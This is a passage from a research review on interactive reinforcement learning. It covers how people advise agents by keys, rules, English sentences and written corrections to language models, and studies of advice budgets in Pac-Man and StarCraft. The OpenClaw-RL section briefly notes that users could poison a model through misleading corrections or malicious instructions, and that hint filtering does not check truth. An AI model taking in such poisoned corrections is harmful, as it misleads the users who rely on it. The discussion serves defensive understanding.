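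*The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, a talk by Feigh and Krening (2018), includes the participants' own explanations. One said of the agent that took criticism, "I felt powerless to direct future actions", and mentioned being unable to stop it from jumping into the radiation. Another did not understand how the agent would use the criticism, and a third wanted to give more complex advice. Similarly, players in Sophie's Kitchen who had only a reward slider tried to use it to give directions.

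The agents in that comparison differed both in the kind of message they received and in how they processed it. In a follow-up with 24 people, Feigh and Krening kept the spoken directions and varied only how the agent obeyed them. The standard version followed an instruction for one step. The others followed it for five steps, followed it only some of the time, or waited two seconds before acting on it. People found the five-step agent the least frustrating and the delayed one the most frustrating.

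*Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with arrow keys in a maze that the trainer could only partly see. One study had 24 participants, and another, in which the agent failed if it entered water, had 30. The agent that obeyed with a probability of 60% now received the worst ratings. The two-second delay was no longer a serious problem, and in the maze with water the delayed agent caused the least frustration. Srivastava and colleagues recommend a short delay when trainers can't see everything, to give them time to decide. The pause in Sophie's Kitchen served a similar purpose, but there the robot waited before the click rather than after it.

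When the researchers asked people to explain their rankings, 67% in the first study and 50% in the second mentioned whether the agent followed advice, making it the most common factor in frustration. Response speed came up in 33% and 47% of the answers. By these standards, Chen and Hickey's buttons are likely to be frustrating, because the car neither obeys a key press nor immediately shows that it has received one.

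A frustrated trainer may also press the key again, which would make over-training more likely, but the evidence on this is mixed. Srivastava and colleagues report that the delayed agent received the most advice of the four when trainers could see the whole map, but the least in the partly hidden maze without water. Its two-second delay was also much shorter than the hundreds of steps that could pass before Chen and Hickey's program first trained on a suggestion. Srivastava and colleagues found a clearer effect when an agent ignored some of the advice. In their first study, trainers generally gave less advice to the agents they met later in the session, perhaps because they were tired, but this drop did not occur with the agent that ignored 40% of their advice.

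### Displays that change how people teach

If trainers repeat themselves because they can't tell what the agent has learned, one remedy is to show them. Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015) tested two displays for this purpose in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, with an agent that learned to play Tetris. People taught it by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval, so they gave evaluative feedback, not suggestions. The agent used TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's feedback and chooses the action with the highest prediction.

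Participants trained the agent over the internet, as often as they liked during seven days. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty, and a third saw a chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. The analysis covered 51 people.

| Display | People | Feedback, relative to no display | Lines cleared per game after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
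| None | 16 | 1 | 927 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 3.9 times | 645 |
| Performance | 16 | 1.7 times | 1,242 |

The people who saw the uncertainty chart gave by far the most feedback, yet their agents played worst. The differences in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in lines cleared were not (p = 0.24 for uncertainty and 0.27 for performance). The study is therefore good evidence that a display changes how much feedback people give, but only weak evidence about how it affects the agent.

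The uncertainty group trained for 1.3 times as long as the group with no display and gave roughly three times as much feedback per minute. The performance group trained for 2.2 times as long as the group with no display but gave slightly less feedback per minute. They seem to have spent more of their time watching the agent play.

The reason may lie in how the program calculated uncertainty. It found the three most similar situations in which the trainer had already given feedback and averaged their distances from the current one, with weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. If those distances are 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. Once the trainer presses a key, the current situation counts as the nearest one, at a distance of 0. The three distances are then 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty falls to 6 whether the trainer pressed the right key or the wrong one.

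Li and colleagues suspected that some people were pressing keys just to lower the bars, and they summarise the lesson with the management saying "you get what you measure". To test their suspicion, they took the recorded sessions of the group with no display and added random approval or disapproval in situations where the trainer had given none. When they did this 25% of the time, the agents' final performance and average uncertainty came close to those of the uncertainty group. Random key presses could therefore have caused the lower scores, although the test doesn't prove that people pressed keys at random.

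*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) reports a user study in which 12 people gave demonstrations to a robot arm. In one condition, the robot told them which feature of the task it did not understand. Their next demonstrations varied much more on that feature, as intended. In a task about keeping a suitable distance from a person, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with it. But the demonstrations became less controlled on other features, such as the position relative to the table. As with the uncertainty chart, people concentrated on what the display showed and paid less attention to the rest.

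A display can instead compare what the trainer meant to teach with what the learner learned. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle with coloured shapes. Before each lesson, people wrote down what they wanted to teach, and a language model matched this description to the concepts the robot could learn. If someone wanted to teach "different shapes and colors" but showed three tokens with three colours and only two shapes, the robot learned only the colour rule, and the program told the teacher that the lesson had partly matched the intention. This feedback led to better teaching than reporting the robot's performance or giving no feedback.

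Richter and colleagues define the mismatch score behind these messages as 1 minus the fraction of the robot's learned concepts that the teacher intended. In this example the robot learned one concept and the teacher had intended it, so the formula gives 0, a perfect match. The paper gives 0.5, which is 1 minus the fraction of the teacher's intended concepts that the robot learned. The difference matters because, with the published formula, a teacher couldn't tell from the score that the robot had failed to learn about shapes.

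Without a display, people judge learning by what they see the agent do, which can mislead them. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but people still adjusted their timing and exaggerated their movements to help it because its gaze and responses made it look as if it was learning. Trainers can also miss real learning, as Chen and Hickey's were at risk of doing, because a robot may update its policy continuously while the trainer notices nothing until the change in behaviour is large.

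### Could a display limit over-training?

The closest test comes from a later version of Sophie's Kitchen, in which the robot used its gaze to show when it was uncertain and what it might do next. According to Li and colleagues, people then gave less redundant guidance, but the robot did not learn any better. This is encouraging because it shows that a display can reduce redundant guidance as well as increase the amount of teaching. But the robot in Sophie's Kitchen carried out the guidance and learned from the result, so redundant guidance did little harm. The test could not show whether reducing it would protect an agent that learns from suggestions it has never tried.

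For Chen and Hickey's car, a useful display would probably have to show the suggestions separately from the agent's own experience. After fifteen presses of the right arrow, the trainer might see that the car had received fifteen suggestions to turn right at this junction, had turned right five times and had earned an average reward of 0.2. With the uncertainty chart, people are likely to keep pressing the key if doing so moves the bar in the desired direction. A bar that moved only when the car had tried the suggested action would avoid this problem. Showing only the score would not be enough either, because the better-scoring agents in Time Warp ended up slightly behind.

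Trainers could also be taught, which was one of Chen and Hickey's own proposals. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes an interface where people practise before they start training. They set a reward with a slider and see the state, action and reward side by side, while the exercises change one of these factors at a time. In the practice task, for example, people discover that the correct reward depends on the distance from the target, not the direction of movement. A similar exercise could let people give one suggestion and then fifteen, and see how each amount affects the agent's choices.

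None of these studies measured whether a display or an exercise prevents over-training by stored suggestions. Recent user studies have mostly looked at kinds of feedback other than suggestions. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), expert users compared examples of an agent's behaviour, either in pairs or in larger groups on an interactive display. After the same 21 minutes of work, the group display produced the better policy in seven of ten sessions. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated an agent's behaviour and reported a low workload (2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7). The same paper cites a review which found that fewer than half of the methods for learning from human preferences published between 2012 and 2024 had been tested with anyone other than the researchers themselves.

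A direct test would need little new equipment. Researchers could give two groups the same suggestion buttons, show only one group how often the agent had tried each suggested action, and compare the number of key presses and the agents' final performance. Some trainers would need to have a mistaken idea of the task, because correct suggestions alone would reveal little about whether the display stops people from repeating bad ones.

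## Advice given in words, from compiled rules to language models

A trainer who presses a key suggests an action only for that moment. With a sentence, the trainer can also say when the action applies, such as whenever an enemy is close. The agent can then reuse the advice, even in situations the trainer never watched. This saves the trainer work, but a mistake in the advice also affects more of the agent's decisions. A program must also first translate the sentence into a form that can influence the agent's choices.

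### Compiling a rule into a neural network

*Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) presents an agent that accepts instructions at any time during training. The agent learns by Q-learning, using a neural network to calculate the Q-values. An observer occasionally writes a short program in a simple language of if-then rules and loops. A compiler turns this program into new units in the network, and later experience adjusts those units. *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994) presented a first version of the design.

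The first version played a video game with enemies, obstacles and rewards to collect. Nandivada (2000) describes it in *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, a set of lecture slides on the 1994 paper. The agent could move or push in four directions, or do nothing. It divided its surroundings into sectors centred on itself, and its inputs were the percentage of each sector filled by each type of object. One rule was that if an enemy was near to the west and an obstacle was near to the north, the agent should move east and then north.

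The compiler first expresses "near" and "west" in terms of the agent's inputs, for instance as a high enemy percentage in the closest western sector. It then adds a hidden unit, which sits between the network's inputs and outputs and should become active only when both conditions hold. Suppose each condition connects to the unit with a weight of 4, and the unit's threshold is 6. When both conditions hold, the unit receives 8, which is 2 above the threshold, and the usual S-shaped function converts this into an activation of 0.88. When only one holds, the unit is 2 below the threshold and its activation is 0.12.

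Next, the compiler connects the unit to the output for moving east. If this connection has a weight of 0.5, the rule adds 0.44 to the Q-value of moving east when both conditions hold, and only 0.06 when one is missing. These weights are invented for illustration. The agent can still act against the advice. If it already values moving west at 0.6 more than moving east, the rule will not change its choice.

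The second half of the rule needs memory, because the enemy and the obstacle may be in different sectors once the agent has moved. The compiler therefore adds a second hidden unit, which becomes active if the first unit was active on the previous step and the agent then moved east. When active, it raises the Q-value of moving north. If the agent moved randomly instead of going east, the second unit stays inactive and the agent drops the plan. Loops use the same kind of memory, as in another rule that told a surrounded agent to keep pushing and moving east for as long as it could.

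From then on, Q-learning treats the new connections like any others. Suppose the network's estimate for moving east is 1.44, including 0.44 from the rule, but the agent moves east and the target is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.5, the connection from the rule's unit changes by 0.5 × (0.6 − 1.44) × 0.88 = −0.37, falling from 0.5 to 0.13, so one bad result removes most of the rule's influence. The update also adjusts the connections from the two conditions, so the agent can gradually refine the rule, for example by learning that it works only when the enemy is very close. In Chen and Hickey's car, by contrast, a false record stays in the replay memory and the program keeps training on it.

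### What good advice achieved

Maclin and Shavlik tested four pieces of advice in the game. The agents trained for 1,000 episodes, received one piece of advice and trained for another 2,000, while unaided agents trained for 3,000. Nandivada gives these averages:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
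| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| When surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

The total reward rose by between 30% and 52%. Agents advised on eliminating enemies captured almost three times as many as the unaided agents, and those advised on being surrounded survived 41% longer. The agents therefore seem to have used the content of each rule rather than simply benefiting from a larger network. However, the agents that survived longest did not earn the highest reward, so an observer can successfully teach a behaviour that is not the most valuable one.

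In another experiment, the observer gave the advice before training, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000, and the agents ended with about the same reward in all three cases. An observer can therefore wait to see which mistakes persist before writing a rule, although early advice can help for more of the training. The first version accepted only one piece of advice at a time. In the 1996 paper, Maclin and Shavlik report that additional advice produced further gains, and that compiling the advice into the network worked better than a simpler way of using it.

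The four rules in the table were all sensible, so these gains do not measure how well the agent copes with bad advice. According to the slides, Q-learning can "wash out" poor advice, as happened to the connection in the example above. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) cites Maclin's 1995 dissertation for the finding that an agent recovers from bad advice reasonably quickly. To recover, the agent has to act on the rule and see the result. A rule that wrongly discourages an action could last longer, because the agent would seldom try the action and find out that the rule was wrong.

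### English advice for football players

Few people want to learn a programming language to help an agent, so Kuhlmann and colleagues worked on translating advice from English. Their test was part of a simulated football game in which three players try to keep the ball from two opponents on a field 20 metres square. The player with the ball chooses to hold it or pass, and the team earns a constant reward for every step it keeps possession.

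The program translates phrase by phrase. Given "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", it first replaces "player 2 has the ball" with a formal condition and "pass to player 10" with a formal action. It then joins player 2 to the action to form an instruction, and joins the condition to the instruction to form a rule. The program learned these replacements from 500 formal coaching statements for which the researchers had written English versions. It translated about a third of new sentences completely correctly and most of the others mostly correctly, but a mostly correct translation can still name the wrong player.

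A separate advice unit applies the rules. When a rule's condition holds, the unit adds 2.0 to the value of an action the rule recommends, or subtracts 2.0 from the value of one it advises against. These amounts never change, but the agent can cancel them by adjusting its own estimates. If holding the ball is really worth 10 and a rule recommends it, the agent can learn an estimate of 8, which the advice raises to 10.

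The researchers trained the players five times with each of four rules. Advice to hold the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres clearly helped, as did advice to pass to a teammate in a quarter of the field without opponents. With either rule, the players kept the ball for longer but did not learn faster. Advice to pass along an open lane helped less, and advice not to pass along the edge of the field brought no consistent benefit.

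Players given several rules at once usually performed worse than players given a single rule, though still better than players given none. One possible reason is that conflicting rules cancel each other. If one rule adds 2.0 to holding and another adds 2.0 to passing, the difference between the two actions doesn't change. Three rules favouring the same action would add 6.0 to it, so a trainer who entered several versions of the same mistaken rule would make the mistake harder for the agent to unlearn. Kuhlmann and colleagues tested the translation and the advice unit separately, so their results do not show how much a mistranslated sentence would hurt the team's performance.

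### One rule instead of hundreds of suggestions

*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) tests how much work rules can save by comparing agents that forget each suggestion after using it, agents that store it for the same state, and agents that store a rule for many states. All the trainers in the study were artificial. Spoken directions, like those Krening (2018) describes, also persist, but only in the states where the agent followed them.

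Their first task was the underpowered car in a valley. The car must rock back and forth to build up momentum, and the program divides its positions and speeds into 400 states. Two rules cover them all: accelerate right when moving right, and otherwise accelerate left. The second task was a car that drives around obstacles. It has eight two-valued collision sensors and nine speeds, which gives 2⁸ × 9 = 2,304 states. It also had two rules: turn left if there is something on the right, and turn right if there is something on the left.

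| Task and area the trainer knew | Suggestions for single states | Rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valley, everywhere | 254 | 2 |
| Valley, left slope | 227 | 3 |
| Valley, lower half of left slope | 139 | 3 |
| Valley, bottom only | 45 | 3 |
| Car among obstacles | 232 | 2 |

In each row, the two kinds of trainer passed on the same knowledge, and the agents performed about equally well. Storing advice had already greatly reduced the trainer's work. In the valley, a trainer whose agent forgot every suggestion gave 134,590 suggestions per experiment, while an otherwise identical trainer whose agent remembered them gave 255. The first number is somewhat artificial, because the program kept advising at almost half of all steps long after a person would have given up.

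Rules also take more thought than key presses, and Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long people need to write them. In the earlier valley experiment with students, each suggestion took half a second. At that pace, 254 suggestions take about two minutes, so two rules would save time only if the trainer could write each one in less than a minute.

The researchers did make it easier to correct a rule. Suppose the car is about to turn left because of an obstacle on its right, but there is also an obstacle on its left. If the trainer disagrees with the turn, the program shows the current state beside the earlier one that led to the rule. The trainer only has to identify a relevant difference, here the second obstacle, and choose a better action, such as slowing down. The program stores this as an exception beneath the original rule. The method, called ripple-down rules, lets people extend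 a large set of rules without understanding all of it.

### How quickly the agent stops relying on a rule

Bignold and colleagues tested how stored mistakes harm an agent in the valley, using trainers that were right 94.87% of the time, as the students had been in the earlier experiment. An agent with 255 stored suggestions from such a trainer would have about 13 wrong ones. An agent that always followed stored advice did better than an unaided agent at first. As wrong suggestions accumulated, its performance declined until it could no longer build enough momentum to leave the valley. It could not correct itself because it never tried other actions in states where it had stored advice.

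A second agent learned from equally accurate advice but gradually stopped relying on it. It always carried out a new suggestion at once. When it returned to the same state, it followed the stored advice with a probability that started at 80% and decreased by 5% each episode, and otherwise chose by the usual ε-greedy rule. The agent continued to outperform both the unaided agent and the one that always obeyed, since it had time to learn from its own Q-values which suggestions were wrong.

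If the decrease means five percentage points, the agent stops using stored advice after 16 episodes. An agent that visited a state once in each of those episodes would follow the advice there 0.80 + 0.75 + … + 0.05 = 6.8 times on average. If the probability instead falls by a twentieth of its current value, the average total approaches 16. Either way, one wrong suggestion causes a limited number of bad moves, and the agent sees the real result of each.

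A wrong rule multiplies this number by the number of states it covers. Suppose the trainer confuses left and right, and tells the car to turn right when either of two sensors on the right detects an obstacle. This covers three of the four combinations of those sensors, or 1,728 of the 2,304 states. Many of these may never occur, but if the car passes through 50 of them in every episode, it will make about 340 wrong turns before it stops using the rule, compared with about seven for a wrong suggestion in one state. But a car that keeps turning into obstacles is easy to notice, and the trainer can fix the rule with one correction, while 50 separate wrong suggestions would need 50.

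Bignold and colleagues did not test a reversed rule like this, but they found that correct advice can cause harm if the agent relies on it for too long. Agents whose trainers knew only the bottom of the valley ended up behaving worse than unaided agents, whether they had received 45 suggestions or three rules. The researchers think the agents' reliance on advice declined too slowly, so they still followed it when they should have been learning for themselves.

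The decline also follows a fixed timetable, regardless of how well the advice works. If one timetable applies to all stored advice, as the description suggests, a good rule given after the probability reaches zero would affect only the step at which the trainer gave it. In Maclin and Shavlik's agent, by contrast, rules lose influence only when results contradict them, and late advice worked as well as early advice.

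### How a written reply trains a language model

Compiled rules require a formal language or a translator with a limited vocabulary, but a language model can take a correction in ordinary words, and its users already write many such corrections. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that trains a model on these corrections while people are using it. They tested it mainly on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can carry out tasks on a user's computer.

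In reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy, the conversation so far is the state, and the model's response is the action. The model generates the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the model answers a question about a document without opening the document, and the user writes, "you should have checked the file first". The system turns this reply into two training signals.

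The first is a score of +1, 0 or −1, which a second language model, the judge, assigns after reading the response and the user's reaction. Here the score would probably be −1, and training would then make all the tokens of the response less likely. The score is a form of evaluative feedback and contains no information about the file.

For the second signal, the judge decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge writes a short hint, such as "check the file before answering". The program adds the hint to the original conversation and calculates how likely the model's original tokens would have been with the hint present. The teacher is therefore the same model with the hint added. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it.

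At each position in the response, the program compares the four tokens that the model considered most likely. For each one, it calculates

A = p × clip(log p(with hint) − log p, −1, +1)

Here p is the token's original probability, and the weight in front is p rescaled so that the four weights add up to 1. The clip limits the difference between the logarithms to between −1 and +1. A positive A makes the token more likely, and a negative A makes it less likely.

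In a simplified case with only two tokens, the model starts its answer with "The" with probability 0.8 and "First" with probability 0.2. With the hint, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7. For "The", the difference in logarithms is −0.98, so A = 0.8 × −0.98 = −0.78. For "First", the difference is 1.25, which the clip reduces to 1, so A = 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The update makes the model less likely to answer straight away and somewhat more likely to start with a preliminary step. After enough such updates, it should check the file without the user having to mention it.

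As with a key press in Chen and Hickey's system, the agent learns from the suggestion without trying it. The program calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities at each position of the old response, but it doesn't generate a new response to test whether checking the file would have led to a better answer.

### Simulated users with simple preferences

Wang and colleagues measured how many sessions the model needed to learn a user's preferences. A larger language model played three users. A student wanted homework help that did not look AI-written, so the answers had to avoid bold text, numbered lists and boxed results. A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading of at least 100 tokens. A teacher wanted friendly comments with phrases such as "well done!". The tasks came from a collection of school mathematics problems.

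Each session began with a fixed message that did not reveal the preference, and the user asked for changes if the response was unsatisfactory. The model succeeded when its first response met the preference in three sessions in a row. It trained after every 16 samples. The researchers also tested Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that keep information from past conversations without changing the model.

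| Method | Sessions needed, users sharing one model | Sessions needed, one model per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The combination of scores and hints needed the fewest sessions, but its advantage over the memory systems almost disappeared when each user had a separate model. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three preferences are related, so that learning one helps with the others. A shared model also trains more often per session, because three users produce 16 samples sooner than one, and this may contribute to the difference.

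Hints alone were the slowest method by a wide margin, even though a hint contains more information than a score. According to the paper, this is because every response can receive a score, but only some replies contain a usable correction. Hints were therefore most useful here when added to scores.

These results apply to a narrow kind of learning. A program can check for bold text or count tokens, and the simulated users applied their criteria consistently. Success did not depend on whether the homework answers were correct. No two users had opposite preferences for the same task, which would have given a shared model conflicting feedback. Whether a real person's remark about checking a file would lead to lasting and appropriate changes remains untested.

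### Guards against bad corrections

The system limits the effect of a poor hint in several ways. If the judge decides that a reply contains no useful correction, as with "thanks, looks good", the program trains only on the score. The judge can also vote several times on the score, with the majority deciding. In the tests on general computer tasks, however, the judge voted three times per step for the agent that operated graphical programs and only once for the others.

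When the judge does find a correction, it writes three hints. For each hint, the program counts how many of the model's four most likely tokens are still among the top four after it adds the hint. It selects the hint with the largest overlap, because training becomes unstable if a hint makes the model likely to use tokens it would otherwise almost never use. In a test, a larger model needed 12.5 sessions with the selected hints and 16.1 with randomly chosen ones, about the same as the 15.8 it needed with scores alone.

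This selection protects the training process but does not test whether the hint is true. The method favours corrections that ask for small changes, because a hint that leaves all four tokens in place has the highest possible overlap. It could easily accept a false correction that is close to what the model would have written anyway, and might reject a correct one that calls for a very different response in favour of a weaker version.

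The clip limits how much one hint can change the probability of a token. In a test where the model used tools to solve problems, Wang and colleagues found that the clip reduced the tendency of responses to grow ever longer. At the end of training, the program cut off half of the responses for being too long without the clip, and a fifth with it.

The clip applies to each update separately, so it does not limit the total effect when a user repeats the same correction many times. However, the hint should have less effect as the model learns. Once the model begins with "First" as often without the hint as with it, the difference in logarithms is zero and another identical hint has no effect. This makes the method safer against repetition than Chen and Hickey's button, where repeated presses add up. The score has no such limit, so if a user keeps complaining about good responses and the judge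 believes the complaints, each −1 makes those responses less likely.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users could "poison" the model with misleading corrections or malicious instructions, and they call for stronger filtering of the training data. Their experiments did not include such users. A mistake may also be harder to undo than in a system that stores notes, where the user can delete a wrong one, because training changes the model's weights and leaves no separate record of the correction to remove.

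*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes a method that could test a correction before the model learns from it. The model writes an answer, receives a critique and writes a second answer. Training makes the second answer more likely as a response to the original question, so the model should eventually produce it without the critique. The strength of the update depends on the advantage, which measures how good the second answer is relative to a baseline. If the advantage comes from checking the answer, training will not reinforce a worse answer that results from a misleading critique. This works well for a mathematics problem with a known solution, but for a preference such as avoiding bold text, the only available check may be the same user's next reply.

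## Limited advice in Pac-Man and StarCraft

A trainer with a suggestion button can repeat a suggestion as often as they like, just as a person can keep repeating a correction to a language model. An advice budget can prevent this by limiting the total number of suggestions the trainer may give during training. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) studied how best to use one. Their trainers, like those in almost all the experiments below, were programs that had already learned the task, so the results apply to people only by inference. Unlike a person, a program answers instantly, never gets tired and can look up its own Q-value for every action.

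The trainer sees the agent's state and actions but not its estimates. The agent carries out each suggestion and learns from the real result. Torrey and Taylor limited the advice mainly because they hoped such programs would one day teach people, who have limited patience. They also warned that too much advice could hinder an agent that differs greatly from its trainer.

### Four rules for spending advice

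| Rule | When the trainer gives advice | What the trainer needs to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early advising | In every state until the budget runs out | The agent's state |
| Importance advising | When the state is important enough | The agent's state |
| Mistake correcting | When the state is important enough and the agent has announced a different action | The state and the intended action |
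| Predictive advising | When the state is important enough and the trainer expects a different action | The state and the agent's past behaviour |

The importance of a state is the gap between the trainer's highest and lowest Q-values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man is in an empty corridor where the trainer values going left at 1,510 points and going right at 1,500. The importance is 10, so the choice hardly matters. At a junction near a ghost, the values are 1,520 for up, 1,480 for left and 1,130 for down, and the importance is 390. With a threshold of 200, importance advising gives advice only at the junction, while early advising uses one piece of advice in each place. Mistake correcting gives no advice at the junction if the agent announces that it will go up.

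If the agent announces left, mistake correcting uses a piece of advice to gain only 40 points, because the formula compares the best action with the worst one regardless of which action the agent announced. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a trainer that learns when to advise. In one version, the trainer's reward is the advised action's value minus the announced action's value, which would be 40 for correcting left and 390 for correcting down.

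In predictive advising, the trainer predicts the agent's next action instead of having the agent announce it. After each episode, the trainer fits a classifier to the states it saw and the actions the agent chose, then uses this classifier to make its predictions. The predictions are imperfect because the agent keeps changing its policy and sometimes moves at random.

### A thousand pieces of advice in Pac-Man

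Pac-Man earns 10 points for a food pellet, 50 for a power pellet and 200 for eating a ghost, which is possible only for a short time after eating a power pellet. An episode ends when a ghost catches Pac-Man or after 2,000 steps. Torrey and Taylor let each trainer give 1,000 pieces of advice, enough for about half the steps of one well-played episode. An unaided agent needs 400 to 800 episodes to learn the game, so the advice covered a tiny part of training.

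The agents used one of two descriptions of the game. Those with 16 simple features could reach an average of about 2,600 points, and those with seven carefully designed features could reach about 3,800. When trainer and agent shared a description, importance advising taught the agent faster than early advising, and mistake correcting was faster still. Early advising gave the seven-feature agents no significant benefit. Predictive advising matched mistake correcting for the 16-feature agents, although its guesses were right only 79% of the time.

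The advice budget was the same throughout, so the differences came from when the trainer gave advice. However, Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, whereas early advising had nothing to tune. Importance advising with a threshold of zero is the same as early advising, so after this tuning it was unlikely to perform worse than early advising. The small advantage of importance advising is therefore less convincing than the larger advantage of mistake correcting.

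The best pace for giving advice also depended on the agent. Agents with 16 features gained most when the trainer spent nearly all its advice in the first ten episodes. For a seven-feature agent with a similar trainer, mistake correcting worked best when the trainer spread the advice over 100 episodes.

In the valley task with the underpowered car, where trainers had 100 pieces of advice, the advising rules performed more alike. No single move decides an episode, and the classifier predicted the agent's action correctly only about half the time. Mistake correcting and importance advising still tended to have small advantages, but there was much less reason to use predictive advising.

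### Why the starting estimates matter

An agent's starting estimates for actions it has never tried affect whether it repeats what a trainer has shown it. Suppose the trainer advises "up", the update's target is 60 and the learning rate is 0.5. If every estimate starts at an optimistic 100, the estimate for up falls to 80. The untried actions are still at 100, so the agent tries all of them before it repeats the advice. If every estimate starts at a pessimistic 0, the estimate for up rises to 30. It is now the highest, so the agent goes up again the next time it is in that state.

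Torrey and Taylor found that agents with pessimistic initial estimates benefited much more from advice, and used such estimates in all their experiments. The gains they report are therefore for agents whose settings favoured advice. Whether a starting value is pessimistic depends on the task. Zero is low for Pac-Man, who collects points, but high for the car in the valley, which loses a point at every step.

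### A poor trainer in StarCraft

Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, tested a smaller advice budget with trainers of different quality in a duel from the strategy game StarCraft. The agent controls a Marine, a soldier who can shoot from a distance, against a Zergling, a creature that must get close to attack. The Zergling always wins at close range, so the Marine should shoot it from behind a barrier and kill it before it gets around.

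The agent loses 0.3 points per step, and the last step adds the difference in health between the two fighters. An agent that wanders for the full 1,000 steps loses 300 points. Walking straight up to the Zergling and dying gives about −15, and a perfect win gives about 20. Dying quickly therefore gains 285 of the 320 points between the worst and best of these outcomes. An agent that discovers this has little more to gain. Two of its seven actions, attacking and approaching, also usually get it killed unless it is already in the right place.

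Each trainer could give 50 pieces of advice. The good trainer had trained for 500 episodes and averaged 16.2 points, and the poor one had trained for 200 and averaged −10.7. With the good trainer, every advice rule improved on learning without advice, and mistake correcting did significantly better than the other rules. The advised agents typically learned to kill the Zergling from cover without being hurt.

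With the poor trainer, agents settled on dying quickly. Taylor and colleagues explain that finding this second-best solution made the best one much harder to learn. They also write that these agents eventually outperformed their trainer because they had learned to die quickly, but that policy is worth about −15, which is below the trainer's average of −10.7. A few agents learning to win could explain the result, since two winners among 15 agents would raise the agents' average to about −10.3.

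Even so, the advised agents mostly earned more total reward than the unaided ones. The poor trainer may still have done harm, because total reward over training favours any agent that soon stops losing 300 points per episode, even if it does so by dying. An agent can therefore outscore an unaided one throughout the experiment while being further from the best policy. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many agents in each group learned to die, so it is hard to tell how much of the problem came from the advice, as unaided agents could also discover that dying lost fewer points.

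Alternate advising suffered much more than the other rules from the poor trainer. Under this rule, the trainer gives advice only once every few steps until it has used up its budget. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a poor trainer needs a criterion for deciding when to advise, but early advising has none and still did well. Its uninterrupted advice may have helped by carrying the agent through a complete sequence of moves, even a mediocre one.

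### Can too much advice hold an agent back?

Torrey and Taylor raised over-advising only as a possible risk. In their Pac-Man experiments, some trainers saw the game through different features from the agent, and some were less capable than the agent could become, but none did harm. When 16-feature trainers advised seven-feature agents, mistake correcting and predictive advising helped, the other advising rules made no significant difference, and the agents eventually outscored their trainers. Because advice was limited to 1,000 pieces, the experiments could not show what happens when a trainer keeps giving it.

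An earlier experiment compared very different amounts. Torrey and Taylor (2012), in *Towards Student/Teacher Learning in Sequential Decision Tasks*, used a 20-by-20 maze from Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, a thesis on agents that ask for help. Their trainers had practised for only 20 episodes. Some gave advice with the same probability everywhere, decreasing over time. Others adjusted the probability to how often trainer and agent had each updated their estimates for that state:

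p = 1 − (agent's updates) / (trainer's updates)

If the trainer has updated a state 40 times and the agent 10 times, the trainer gives advice with a probability of 75%, subject to an upper limit. The probability reaches zero once the agent has updated the state as often as the trainer. A further setting can delay this, but the best results in the maze did not use it. Agents with these trainers learned about as well as agents with the other trainers on roughly a hundredth of the advice, so nearly all the other trainers' advice was unnecessary in this maze, though it did no visible damage.

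*Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana, 2020) gives the clearest evidence that too much advice can do damage. In its first task, a DQN agent had 50 steps to cross a small grid without stepping into a pit, and received a reward only at the goal. The trainer always knew the shortest path. Over 100,000 steps of training, agents given 5,000 pieces of early advice did reasonably well, but performance collapsed when they were given 50,000. Agents without advice also did poorly, so the extra advice mainly removed the advantage that the smaller amount had given.

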